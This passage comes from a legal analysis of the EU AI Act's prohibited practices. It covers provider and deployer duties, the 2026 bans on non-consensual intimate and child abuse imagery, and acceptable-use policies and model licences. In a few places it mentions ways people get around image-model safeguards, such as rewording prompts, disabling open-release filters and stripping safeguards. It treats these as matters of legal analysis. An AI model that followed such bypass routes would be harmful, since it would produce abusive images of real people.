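Commission guidance may eventually fill some of these gaps. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported plans for guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. The statement *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these, along with separate guidelines on substantial modification. No value-chain guidelines seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk in May, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines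 clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that more guidelines would supplement them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved in July, cover Article 50. According to the law firm Covington, an earlier draft assigned providers the duty to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and deployers the duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition. This division is clear, but it applies to lawful systems.

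### The call-centre tool, party by party

Suppose the developer sells API access to its speech-capable model, the integrator builds the monitoring tool, and an employer in the EU buys it.

The developer must give the AI Office technical documentation on request and must give the integrator the information described in Article 53(1)(b). It does not have to ask what the integrator is building. If its API product counts as a system, the Commission would also expect it to exclude prohibited uses in its terms, give suitable instructions and respond if it learns of the tool. If the product is only a model, those expectations have no clear basis in Article 5.

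The integrator's position is the most straightforward. It is the provider of a system meant to infer employees' emotions at work, and it breaches Article 5 when it first supplies that system in the EU, even if no manager has used it yet. Meeting the high-risk requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, doesn't make the product lawful, because those requirements apply only to systems that the Act permits. A clause telling customers to obey the law would also do little to help if the sales material advertises a weekly chart of employees' anger.

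The employer is the deployer and breaks Article 5 by using the tool. It remains the deployer even if it hires a consultancy to run the dashboard on its behalf and under its control.

If the employer had used a developer's ordinary chatbot instead, there would be no integrator. The developer would be the provider of a general-purpose system and the employer its deployer. The employer's breach would be just as clear, but the developer would probably have broken the law only if it had failed to take the precautions the Commission expects.

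### When the employer builds the tool with a coding agent

Now suppose the employer doesn't buy anything from an integrator. A manager asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to build a dashboard showing how angry each employee sounds. The agent writes a script that sends recordings to a speech model, matches the results to staff records and displays them on the dashboard.

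The employer has now developed the system and put it into service for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer, and commits two prohibited acts where it previously committed one. The European Commission gives a similar example of a public authority that builds a scoring system in-house.

The coding agent is itself a system with its own provider. That provider supplied a tool for writing software, and it would be a stretch to say that it placed an emotion recognition system on the market. But if the employer has the agent listen to the calls every week and report on them, without building a separate program, the agent is the system inferring emotions, and its provider is in the same position as the chatbot's provider.

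| How the employer gets its anger scores | Provider of the system | Deployer | Who else is likely to know the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a tool from an integrator | Integrator | Employer | The integrator |
| Uploads calls to a chatbot | Chatbot's developer | Employer | Nobody, unless the developer checks |
| Has a coding agent build a tool | Employer | Employer | Nobody, unless the agent's provider checks |
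| Has the agent analyse the calls itself | Agent's provider | Employer | Nobody, unless the agent's provider checks |

The law applies to the employer in every row. Without the integrator, there is no company that had to know what the tool was for and had to advertise it to find customers, and that an authority could have found by reading its website.

Coding agents also make it easier for someone to do this without the company's approval. The Commission attributes employees' actions to their employer when they act within its procedures and under its control. It is less clear who the deployer is if a team leader builds the dashboard over a weekend and tells nobody. Article 4, as amended, requires companies to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their understanding of the systems they work with and the harm these can cause. It does not require companies to guarantee any particular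 level of literacy.

### Should duties fall mainly on the deployer?

The case for putting most of the burden on deployers is that they choose the use. An employer that uses a system to score voices, for example, knows whether the voices belong to customers or staff, whether the scores go to a coach or to human resources, and whether a safety exception applies. It can also stop using the system. The developer knows none of this and has thousands of other customers, most of whom use the model harmlessly.

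In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued that regulation should focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than on the pre-trained model. Otherwise, the developer of a versatile model would have to assess the risks of every conceivable use, which only the largest companies might be able to afford. They also proposed minimum standards for all large models and cooperation along the AI value chain.

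Teichmann thinks it makes sense for the burden to move to whoever deploys an open-source model, because the developer gives up direct control over how people use the model once it releases the weights.

The case for sharing duties with upstream suppliers is that deployers don't know enough about the systems they use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft funded, argues that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. It would keep the user primarily responsible, but would also give suppliers duties according to their contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For example, a small company that buys a customer-service chatbot can hardly tell whether training has taught it to manipulate people, while the developer can at least test for this.

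I think each side is right about different prohibitions. The paper's argument is strongest where an AI does something its user neither wanted nor expected, and much weaker for the call-centre employer, who wanted what the tool delivered.

Another practical argument for sharing duties, even when a breach is deliberate, is that authorities could supervise a few dozen developers more easily than every workplace in Europe. The counterargument is that developers can act only on misuse they can detect, and that detecting more would require them to read their customers' data. The Commission rules out general monitoring of deployers for this reason.

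Whether shared duties let each party blame another depends on how the law divides them. Under the Commission's reading of Article 5, a supplier's failure does not reduce the employer's responsibility, so upstream duties add a second responsible party.

### Product liability for makers of components

Injured people may also be able to sue. The European Commission notes that the prohibitions do not affect liability under other laws. One such law is the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A model inside someone else's application could be such a component, so its developer could also be liable.

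If a wellbeing chatbot pushes a user into dangerous exercise and the user has a heart attack, the user could sue the company that sold the chatbot and, if a defect in the model caused the harm, the model's developer too. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt from this liability.

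The Directive offers much less to the call-centre employee. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. An employee whose manager has a chart of their moods would need to show a medically recognised psychological injury and trace it to a defect in the tool, and a tool that measures anger accurately may not be defective.

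## When supplying a general-purpose system is itself prohibited

A supplier can break Article 5 without intending any banned use, but how easily depends on the ban. For the eight original prohibitions, a supplier's responsibility for its customers' misuse rests mainly on the Commission's non-binding Guidelines, whereas for the two that the Digital Omnibus added, it is part of the law. A company that offers an image generator without adequate safeguards can break these two bans even if it never intended the generator to be used to make intimate images.

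### What the Guidelines expect of suppliers

The European Commission tells providers not to supply any system, including a general-purpose one, that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. It bases this on Article 5, most of which covers supply as well as use, so a supplier can itself breach the article. It also expects safeguards to be proportionate, "effective and verifiable", which implies that a provider should be able to show an authority that they work.

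The word "directly" could matter a great deal. A manager who uploads recordings to a chatbot uses the system directly, while an integrator that builds a separate product on a developer's API uses it less directly. The Commission does not explain whether the developer must consider what integrators will build. It does say that the prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems supplied for integration into other systems, which suggests that the developer has some responsibility.

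The Commission's main example is a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people. Before release, its provider should design it safely, build in technical safeguards, restrict some uses, and give users information and control. This is realistic because the danger comes from the chatbot's own behaviour, which the provider can test by simulating thousands of conversations with lonely or indebted users.

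The same approach works badly for the call-centre tool. The model outputs the same word, such as "angry", whether the voice belongs to an employee, a customer or an actor. If the provider allows judgements about emotion, the manager can misuse them, but blocking them all would also block the lawful ones. The Commission therefore asks for little more than instructions and terms of use here. Whether the provider should also monitor customers depends on how it supplies the system and what information it already has.

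A provider must act once it becomes aware of misuse, which in the Commission's example might happen because it runs the system on its own platform and performs checks. This creates an awkward incentive not to check, because a provider that performs no checks will learn of less misuse and so have to do less about it.

The larger weakness is legal, because point (f) bans placing an emotion recognition system on the market but does not mention safeguards, foreseeable misuse or a duty to respond to reports. A company facing a fine could also cite the Commission's advice to read the prohibitions narrowly.

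### The two bans added in 2026

Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that generation or alteration. Posting a holiday photograph, or even posing for a nude one, does not count as consent to a new image made from it.

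Under the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, an image is "realistic" if the person looks real, even if the scene does not. A believable image of a colleague naked on the moon would count, but a cartoon of the same colleague would not. The ban does not cover clothes-fitting apps that keep intimate parts covered, images of people who are not identifiable, or edits to an existing intimate picture that do not expose more of the body, such as changing the background. Doctors may also use such systems to diagnose or treat patients who cannot consent.

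Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as an existing EU directive defines it. The material does not have to show an identifiable child, and according to the preamble, wholly synthetic images also count. People who have a defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime, are exempt.

A new paragraph, (1a), then sets out when these bans apply to suppliers. Supplying a system that generates the material is a breach only if one of two conditions holds:

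- **Intended purpose:** making the banned material is what the provider intends the system for.
- **Missing safeguards:** the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

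The intended-purpose condition covers an app advertised as able to undress people in photographs. Like most older use-based bans, it has the weakness that a supplier can describe its product as something else. The missing-safeguards condition applies however the supplier describes the product. An authority would examine what the system produces when an ordinary user asks for such images, and what the supplier has done to prevent them.

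An authority must establish both parts of the missing-safeguards condition. A powerful image model with good safeguards is lawful, and so is a system with no safeguards that cannot generate a convincing human body. "Reproducible" seems to exclude flukes, such as one explicit image among millions that nobody can generate again. The reference to technical modification distinguishes someone who types a clever prompt from someone who retrains the model.

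The supplier of a general-purpose image system can break a use-based ban without stating a banned purpose, which is the clearest answer to the first premise of the sceptical argument.

### What counts as a safeguard

Recital 12 of the preamble lists possible safeguards. Before release, a developer can remove explicit images from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. While the system is running, the developer can screen prompts and use a second model, called a classifier, to recognise and block explicit outputs. Afterwards, the developer can look for patterns of abuse, take reports and act on them. The list also includes restrictions on use, such as those in a supplier's terms.

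These measures are "adequate" if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also account for attempts to get around them that require no significant technical modification. If users discover that asking for "a medical illustration" defeats the filter, the provider has to fix it, even if only a few determined people exploit the gap.

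The regulation distinguishes between providers that keep control of a system and those that do not. A company that runs its generator on its own website could also be expected to follow up and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. For other releases, such as the open-source ones the preamble mentions, the corrective measures need only be reasonable for the way the provider distributed the system, since a developer cannot patch copies on other people's computers.

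Services that lawfully make intimate images, such as one for adults who want explicit pictures of themselves, face a further requirement. Their safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

Testing these safeguards raises a legal problem, because testers have to try to make the system produce child sexual abuse material. The preamble allows legitimate testing of this kind only where national law provides a defence, so a safety team's legal position may vary between member states.

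### Users are in breach only if they mean it

A deployer breaks the two new bans only by using a system for the purpose of generating or altering the banned material. This applies whether the system was built for that purpose, lacked safeguards, or had safeguards that the deployer got around. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected generator to make pictures of sofas does not break the bans, and neither does someone who gets an explicit image by accident.

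This division of responsibility is clearer than the one for the original prohibitions. The supplier is responsible for the state of the product and the deployer for what it intended to do, so neither can excuse itself by blaming the other.

It is less clear how the ban applies to private individuals. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights blog, Alexandersson (2026) treats anyone who makes such an image on a home computer as breaking Article 5 directly. However, the Act's exemption for purely personal use would protect that person unless the activity is criminal. Making child sexual abuse material is a crime across the EU, but for images of adults, the answer may depend on whether the member state punishes making them or only sharing them. Alexandersson accepts that national criminal law will deal with most private users.

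### Applying the test to four suppliers

Suppose four companies offer image tools in the EU, and each tool can edit a photograph of a real person convincingly.

A company that runs its generator on its own servers, with refusal training, a prompt filter and a classifier that checks every image, is probably not breaking the prohibition, even though its filters will sometimes fail. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer on the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts asking for nude or sexual images of a person, and that users can get around these blocks. One successful trick does not make the safeguards inadequate, but they might be inadequate if a trick works every time, users have reported it, and the company has done nothing about it for months.

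Another company runs a similar generator but has no filters. It advertises the generator for product photography, and its terms of use forbid illegal content. The intended purpose is harmless, but undressing the person in a photograph is a foreseeable result that any user can reproduce. The company is very likely in breach from the day it offers the service in the EU, since the text does not require an authority to find a victim first. The terms of use count as a safeguard, but an unenforced ban falls well short of the state of the art when competitors screen every image.

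A third company publishes an open-weight model. Two separate issues arise here, and people often run them together.

An open-source licence gives the company no protection, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not extend to Article 5. But a file of weights may not be a system, and Alexandersson thinks it is not obvious that distributing weights alone is covered. If the company bundles the weights with a program that runs them, the missing-safeguards condition probably applies.

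Much then depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Many open releases come with a separate safety filter that a user can switch off by changing a line or two of code. This is a technical modification, but it takes about a minute and the instructions are easy to find. If "significant" refers to the effort, the company has to anticipate the change. If it refers to the effect on the system, removing the only safeguard is significant, and the company may not have to anticipate it. The regulation does not settle which meaning applies. An open-weight developer would be prudent to rely on measures inside the model, such as removing explicit images from the training data, because these remain after the model is downloaded. Users can undo them too, but this takes data, computing power and some skill.

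The last company is an integrator that takes an open-weight model, removes the safeguards and sells access under its own brand. This makes it the provider of a new system. If it advertises undressing, it meets the intended-purpose condition, and if it sells an "uncensored" general image tool, it meets the missing-safeguards condition. Koever reports that the new rules treat anyone who removes safeguards as having made a new system and hold them liable for it. Neither paragraph (1a) nor recital 12 states this explicitly, but it follows from the ordinary definition of a provider. The original developer does not automatically escape liability. If its own system let customers turn off the filter with a setting, an authority could ask whether that system had adequate safeguards.

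Alexandersson goes further on LoRAs, small files of extra weights that hobbyists often use to teach an image model a new subject or style. He argues that someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system, and that sharing the file in the EU is illegal. This fits the aim of the ban, but it is hard to reconcile with his doubt about whether the ban covers weights. A LoRA is even less like a complete system than the model it modifies, because it does nothing until someone loads it into a model.

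### How the provision was drafted

Koever traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament and to public attention after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people in early 2026. Spain proposed a new prohibition in the Council, where national governments negotiate.

The governments disagreed about whether the proposed ban belonged in the Digital Omnibus, whose main purpose was to postpone the high-risk rules before they started to apply in August 2026. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their views from late February. Finland opposed anything that might delay the law, including new prohibited practices. Belgium supported the aim but not a delay, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to analyse the proposal. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Ireland supported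 a ban on systems that "enable" the generation of such material, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

Ireland's caution was sensible, because a ban on systems that merely enable such images could cover almost any capable image model. By April both the Parliament and the Council had proposed a ban, and the debate had turned to its scope. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban but wanted it to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. They argued that nobody can rule out every way around a safeguard, so a provider should not be liable for every conceivable use of its product. They wanted a third party that strips a model's safeguards and builds a new system on it to be responsible for that system.

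The final text is close to this. It requires adequate rather than perfect safeguards, and its reference to significant technical modification has much the same effect as the brief's proposal to exempt systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. The brief also called for apps to ask for the consent of any real person whose image they edit, with exceptions for art and satire, but the regulation calls for consent procedures only in systems meant for intimate material. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the law on 29 June.

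### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

The phrase decides whether a company faces the Act's highest fines, but it does not specify what engineers must build. The preamble provides limited help. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble requires only measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, a lower standard that does not define how much reduction is sufficient. The state of the art also changes over time, and the largest companies set it. A small developer may not be able to afford what OpenAI does, though the measures only have to be reasonable for the specific system.

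Alexandersson expects companies to respond by blocking too much. A tool cannot detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a cautious supplier will block all nudity, and the same filters could later block other kinds of content. He also expects some users to move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad, which may bring new risks.

The best argument for a standard such as "reasonable care" is that the alternatives are worse. A precise rule would have to name particular techniques, and those would be out of date within a year or two. Strict liability for any banned output would amount to a ban on capable image models, since no safeguard is perfect. Liability only for tools made for the purpose would let the unfiltered product-photography service continue. Courts in many countries already apply such standards to doctors and manufacturers, and their rulings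 clarify over time what the standards require.

According to the preamble, the bans are closely tailored because suppliers of ordinary tools only have to take reasonable and adequate measures. That is true of the legal text, but companies may still over-block when they face a large fine for allowing too much and none for refusing too much. The burden is probably modest here, because lawful requests for realistic nude images of identifiable people are a small part of what image tools do. It falls mainly on artists, medical users and adults who want such images of themselves.

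The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, published on 2 December 2026, announced draft guidelines on the two bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Until the Commission finalizes the guidelines, companies have to comply with the bans without a finished official interpretation.

### How other laws judge a supplier's fault

British law has concentrated on tools made for abuse. In January 2026 the government said it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to make it an offence to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent. This design test resembles the EU's intended-purpose condition. As described, the offence would apply to a nudification app but probably not to a general image generator whose owner failed to add filters.

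The same bill, as the government introduced it in 2025, took a similar approach to child sexual abuse material. It covered anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, expressly including electronic information as well as programs. This is narrower than the EU ban because it leaves out general tools with poor safeguards, but broader because it covers a file of weights or a LoRA adapted for the purpose, whether or not that file amounts to a system.

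California's approach relies on notice to the supplier. AB 621, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, strengthened an existing right to sue over sexual deepfakes. It covers both those who run services for making such material and companies whose services keep them in operation, such as web hosts. The law presumes that such a company is in violation if it receives evidence of what its customer is doing and does not stop serving it within 30 days. This could well apply to a model developer whose API powers a nudification site, even if the developer did not foresee that use.

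The EU has nothing quite like this for companies that support a banned system without supplying it. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. For 22 of the 50, the connection was a "gateway" page, which puts a link to AI tools for making such images next to the politician's biography or portrait. Such a page might not supply an AI system at all. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to be liable for "failure to prevent" the harm, an idea from British law. Under the Bribery Act 2010, for instance, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to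 prevent this.

American copyright law has dealt with general-purpose tools the longest, and it has been much more lenient toward suppliers. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because viewers were taping programmes. The Supreme Court held that a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a programme to watch it later was such a use.

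*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people used overwhelmingly to exchange copyrighted music and films. The Court held that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that results, even if the product also has lawful uses. The evidence of intent included the distributors' efforts to attract former users of Napster, a service known for infringement, and their failure to develop filters. The Court added in a footnote that, without other evidence of intent, failing to prevent infringement would not be enough for liability.

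In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were infringing copyright. The Court sided with the provider, holding that a supplier that knows about infringement is not liable unless it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

On these principles, the unfiltered product-photography service would be safe. It has many lawful uses, its owner has not promoted the banned one, and under *Grokster* the absence of filters is not enough by itself to establish liability. Under the EU's missing-safeguards condition, however, the absence of filters is itself the breach. Under California's approach, the company would be at risk only after notice, whereas *Cox* rejected liability based on continuing to serve a customer after notice.

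The difference partly reflects the harm. A record company can be compensated for its losses with money, but someone whose classmates have shared a fake nude image of them cannot undo its spread. The difference also reflects the technology. In 1984, Sony had no practical way to stop a Betamax recorder from taping a particular film, whereas the operator of a hosted image generator can check every picture before anyone sees it. The Court's concern in these cases, that liability might suppress useful products, also applies to AI, and the EU addresses it by letting the product stay on sale if it has safeguards.

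### Could the safeguards test cover the other prohibitions?

Only two of the ten prohibitions have an explicit safeguards test. This is partly because the EU drafted the other eight largely with specialised systems in mind and wrote these two after general image tools had caused a scandal. The main reason, though, is that a supplier can usually recognise a banned image by looking at it. The image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, but a supplier can refuse by default and lose few legitimate customers.

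The contrast could affect how courts read the original prohibitions. A supplier might argue that lawmakers wrote a duty to install safeguards only for points (ba) and (bb), and so chose to leave it out of the others. The opposite reading is at least as good, because paragraph (1a) is drafted as a limit. Supplying a system that generates the material is "only prohibited" if one of the conditions holds. Without that paragraph, points (ba) and (bb) might have covered every system able to produce such images. On this view, the lack of a similar paragraph for the other bans does not show that suppliers have fewer duties under them.

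If lawmakers wanted to extend the test, biometric categorisation would be a good candidate, because a model's guess at someone's religion or sexual orientation from their face is suspect in almost any context. A developer could train the model to refuse such requests, with exceptions for lawful work such as labelling datasets.

The test would also suit manipulation. The European Commission already expects precautions against it, and a written rule would make them binding. The test would be harder to apply to manipulation than to images, because a classifier can judge a picture in a fraction of a second, but a chatbot may manipulate someone over weeks of messages that each look friendly.

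Emotion recognition at work is the difficult case. Almost any chatbot that accepts sound can label a voice as angry, so the banned outcome is foreseeable and reproducible for all of them, and whether supplying one is prohibited would depend entirely on its safeguards. A chatbot could refuse requests that mention employees, but a manager could call them "speakers" and get the same result. A filter strong enough to prevent this would also block lawful research and customer analysis. That would leave the supplier with terms of use and a duty to respond to reports, which is roughly what the Guidelines already describe. Putting that duty in the Act would still make it enforceable.

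Social scoring and crime prediction raise similar problems, because whether there is a breach often depends on what officials do with a score or what other evidence they have. Lawmakers would first have to ban the supply of live facial recognition, since point (h) covers only its use. The Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices every year under Article 112, but adding a safeguards test would require another amendment by the Parliament and the Council.

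## Acceptable-use policies and model licences

For most of the ten prohibitions, suppliers of general-purpose systems address banned uses mainly by forbidding them in their terms. An acceptable-use policy is the part of those terms that lists what customers may not do. Customers accept it when they open an account, and the supplier can close the account of anyone who breaks it.

The sceptic's third premise, that acceptable-use terms do not stop people who intend to break the rule, is right about an employer that has already decided to break it. But a company can also break Article 5 because it has never heard of it, and a supplier's terms may be where it first learns of the ban. Whether the terms help then depends on what they forbid and whether they reach the company that decides how the model is used.

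### What the policies forbid

Early policies varied widely. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Some barred competitors or whole industries from using a model, and developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

The current policies of two leading developers use much of the vocabulary of Article 5. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took its present form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later.

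| Practice | Article 5 | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned everywhere, with the same exceptions | Banned at work and in education, except when "necessary" for those reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Banned for inferring race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Banned for the same list | Banned for inferring any "sensitive attributes" |
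| Social scoring | Banned if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Banned "without notification or their consent" | Banned, along with most other classification of people by behaviour or traits |
| Surveillance | Bans live facial recognition by police in public, with exceptions | Bans tracking people without their consent, and predictive policing | Bans live biometric identification in public by anyone |

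The policies often ban more than the law does. Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition covers tools that score customers' anger, which Article 5 allows. Neither company limits its ban to biometric data, so an employer that asked a chatbot which staff emails sound resentful would break both policies, even though the Commission interprets Article 5 as not covering that use.

Taken literally, OpenAI's ban on evaluating people by their "social behavior" or "personal traits" might cover a manager who asks for help with a performance review. No supplier could fully enforce a ban that broad, so OpenAI has to decide which breaches matter.

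The policies are less strict than the law about consent. Anthropic's section on surveillance, which contains the ban on emotion recognition, does not prohibit analysis "that individuals have agreed to". An employer could therefore argue that its staff agreed when they signed their contracts. Article 5 has no exception for consent to emotion recognition at work. Anthropic also forbids customers to break any applicable law, so its policy still rules out the practice in the EU, but this does not protect a worker in Texas, whose AI law does not ban it.

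OpenAI's separate guide for European customers, *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, understates what the law covers. A copy from July 2026 lists the eight original prohibitions but not the two that the Digital Omnibus added that month, though OpenAI's usage policies do forbid non-consensual intimate content. The guide addresses customers "located or established in the EU", but the Act also covers companies elsewhere if people use the output in the EU. The guide describes banned manipulation as intended to distort behaviour, but Article 5 also covers systems that distort it unintentionally.

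A developer can also change its policy at any time, whereas relaxing Article 5 would take a vote of the Parliament and the Council. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned emotion recognition with no medical or safety exception, and banned scoring people's trustworthiness even with their consent. Anthropic has since relaxed both rules.

### What a policy does in law

The AI Act requires a model developer to include its acceptable-use policy in the information it gives integrators and, under Annex XI, in the documentation it keeps for the AI Office. The Act does not specify what the policy must forbid, and it does not require the developer to enforce it. The pressure to exclude the practices banned by Article 5 comes from the Commission's Guidelines.

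The same terms also protect the provider. The Commission asks providers for little more than terms and instructions against emotion recognition at work, so a well-drafted clause could be much of their defence.

Developers have already cited their terms of use in court. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had extracted its articles with prompts that broke those terms. OpenAI made a similar argument in November 2025 in a suit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The company attributed his death in part to his misuse of the product, since its terms require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid using the service for self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that he had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

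A list of banned uses can also count against the supplier that wrote it. A developer whose policy names emotion recognition at work would struggle to argue in court that this use was unforeseeable. If the developer never looked for breaches, an authority could argue that it knew the risk and did nothing more than prohibit the use in its terms.

Developers very rarely seem to sue paying customers over banned uses. Closing the account is quicker and cheaper, and a developer would struggle to show that it lost money because an employer used the model to read employees' moods. The employees are harmed, but they are not parties to the contract and generally cannot sue to enforce it.

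### How the terms travel down the chain

In the call-centre example, the developer has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the employer. A contract ordinarily binds only those who agree to it, so a contractual ban on emotion recognition binds the employer only if the integrator includes one in its contract with the employer.

Anthropic tries to get around this by applying its policy to "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". A call-centre manager who has never seen the policy has not agreed to it, so the clause probably has little force against the manager. It is more useful against the integrator, because Anthropic can restrict the integrator's account over what its customers do. Losing access to the model would hurt all of those customers at once, so the integrator has a commercial reason to watch for the few whose conduct might lead to a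 restriction.

This matters mostly when the integrator sells configurable software, such as a tool that scores customers' voices but that an employer can switch to score its own call agents. An integrator that itself advertises weekly anger charts breaks the developer's policy directly.

An integrator may leave out the developer's ban or pass on a version that the developer has since replaced. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and professional software, hosts a copy of Anthropic's policy whose wording matches the September 2023 edition, which Anthropic now marks as superseded. Databricks, a data platform, hosts a saved copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from late 2025. Neither copy shows what the developer forbids today.

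An integrator that uses several developers' models has to combine their rules. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, does this on a handbook page. The page, as changed by Chen, lists emotion recognition in words close to Anthropic's and facial recognition databases in words close to OpenAI's.

Cloud companies also set their own rules for the models they host. In 2024 Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* set rules for customers who used OpenAI's models through its cloud, including bans on manipulation and social scoring that resemble those in Article 5. A customer can therefore be bound by strict rules that the model's developer did not write. The developer may also be unable to see how the customer uses the model. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally has no access to what customers send or receive when they use Claude through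 Amazon's or Google's cloud.

OpenAI used to ask integrators what they were building. Its policy changelog records an "App Review" process in early 2022. By October of that year developers no longer had to wait for approval, and in November OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications and moved to monitoring for violations instead. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for platforms that give other people direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications that run on a model. The call-centre integrator would not have to tell OpenAI anything about its product unless OpenAI asked.

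### Licences for downloadable models

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot cut off a user by closing an account, but it can forbid certain uses in a behavioural-use licence. The Responsible AI Licences, a common family of these, also require anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next user. On paper, the restrictions therefore apply to every copy.

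Daniel McDuff and colleagues, in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories, including that of the image generator Stable Diffusion, used such licences by the end of 2023. They grouped the clauses by content and interviewed people who had chosen the licences. They concluded that the clauses needed standardising, because too many variants confuse users and weaken the licences' effect.

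Developers often drop licence restrictions when they build a model into an application. James Jewitt and colleagues measured this "license drift" in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) by tracing licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, to 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers had removed restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a permissive licence. The figure covers all restrictions, not only bans on uses, and it comes from open-source projects, where licences are at least public. It does not show that anyone used these applications for something forbidden. But a company that downloads such an application will find a licence with no bans on use, and has no reason to look for bans in the licences of the underlying model or datasets.

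A developer that discovers a banned use must identify the user before it can sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. Copyright is the more attractive claim because it can be brought even against someone who never agreed to the licence. However, it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, because an automated process produces them.

In the United States, a model developer may be unable to enforce a use restriction through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. The court therefore treated a ban on bots in the licence for the game *World of Warcraft* as only a contractual promise. A model licence's ban on reading employees' emotions looks much the same. The developer would then have only a contract claim,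 which requires the user to have accepted the licence and the developer to prove a loss.

The best-known breach was reported by Reuters in November 2024, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. Six researchers had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, into ChatBIT, a tool meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese military's main research body, and they had trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

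Meta could do little about it. Its licence allowed it to terminate the researchers' rights, which would have obliged them to delete the files, but Meta could not check whether they had done so. It could have sued in California, the forum named in the licence, but a judgment there would have had little effect on a Chinese army research institute. Within days, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use for American national security agencies and their contractors.

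Image models show the same weakness among ordinary users. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt analysed the descriptions of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular with AI image makers. They found almost 35,000 variants made to imitate a particular person, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, and some imitated people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

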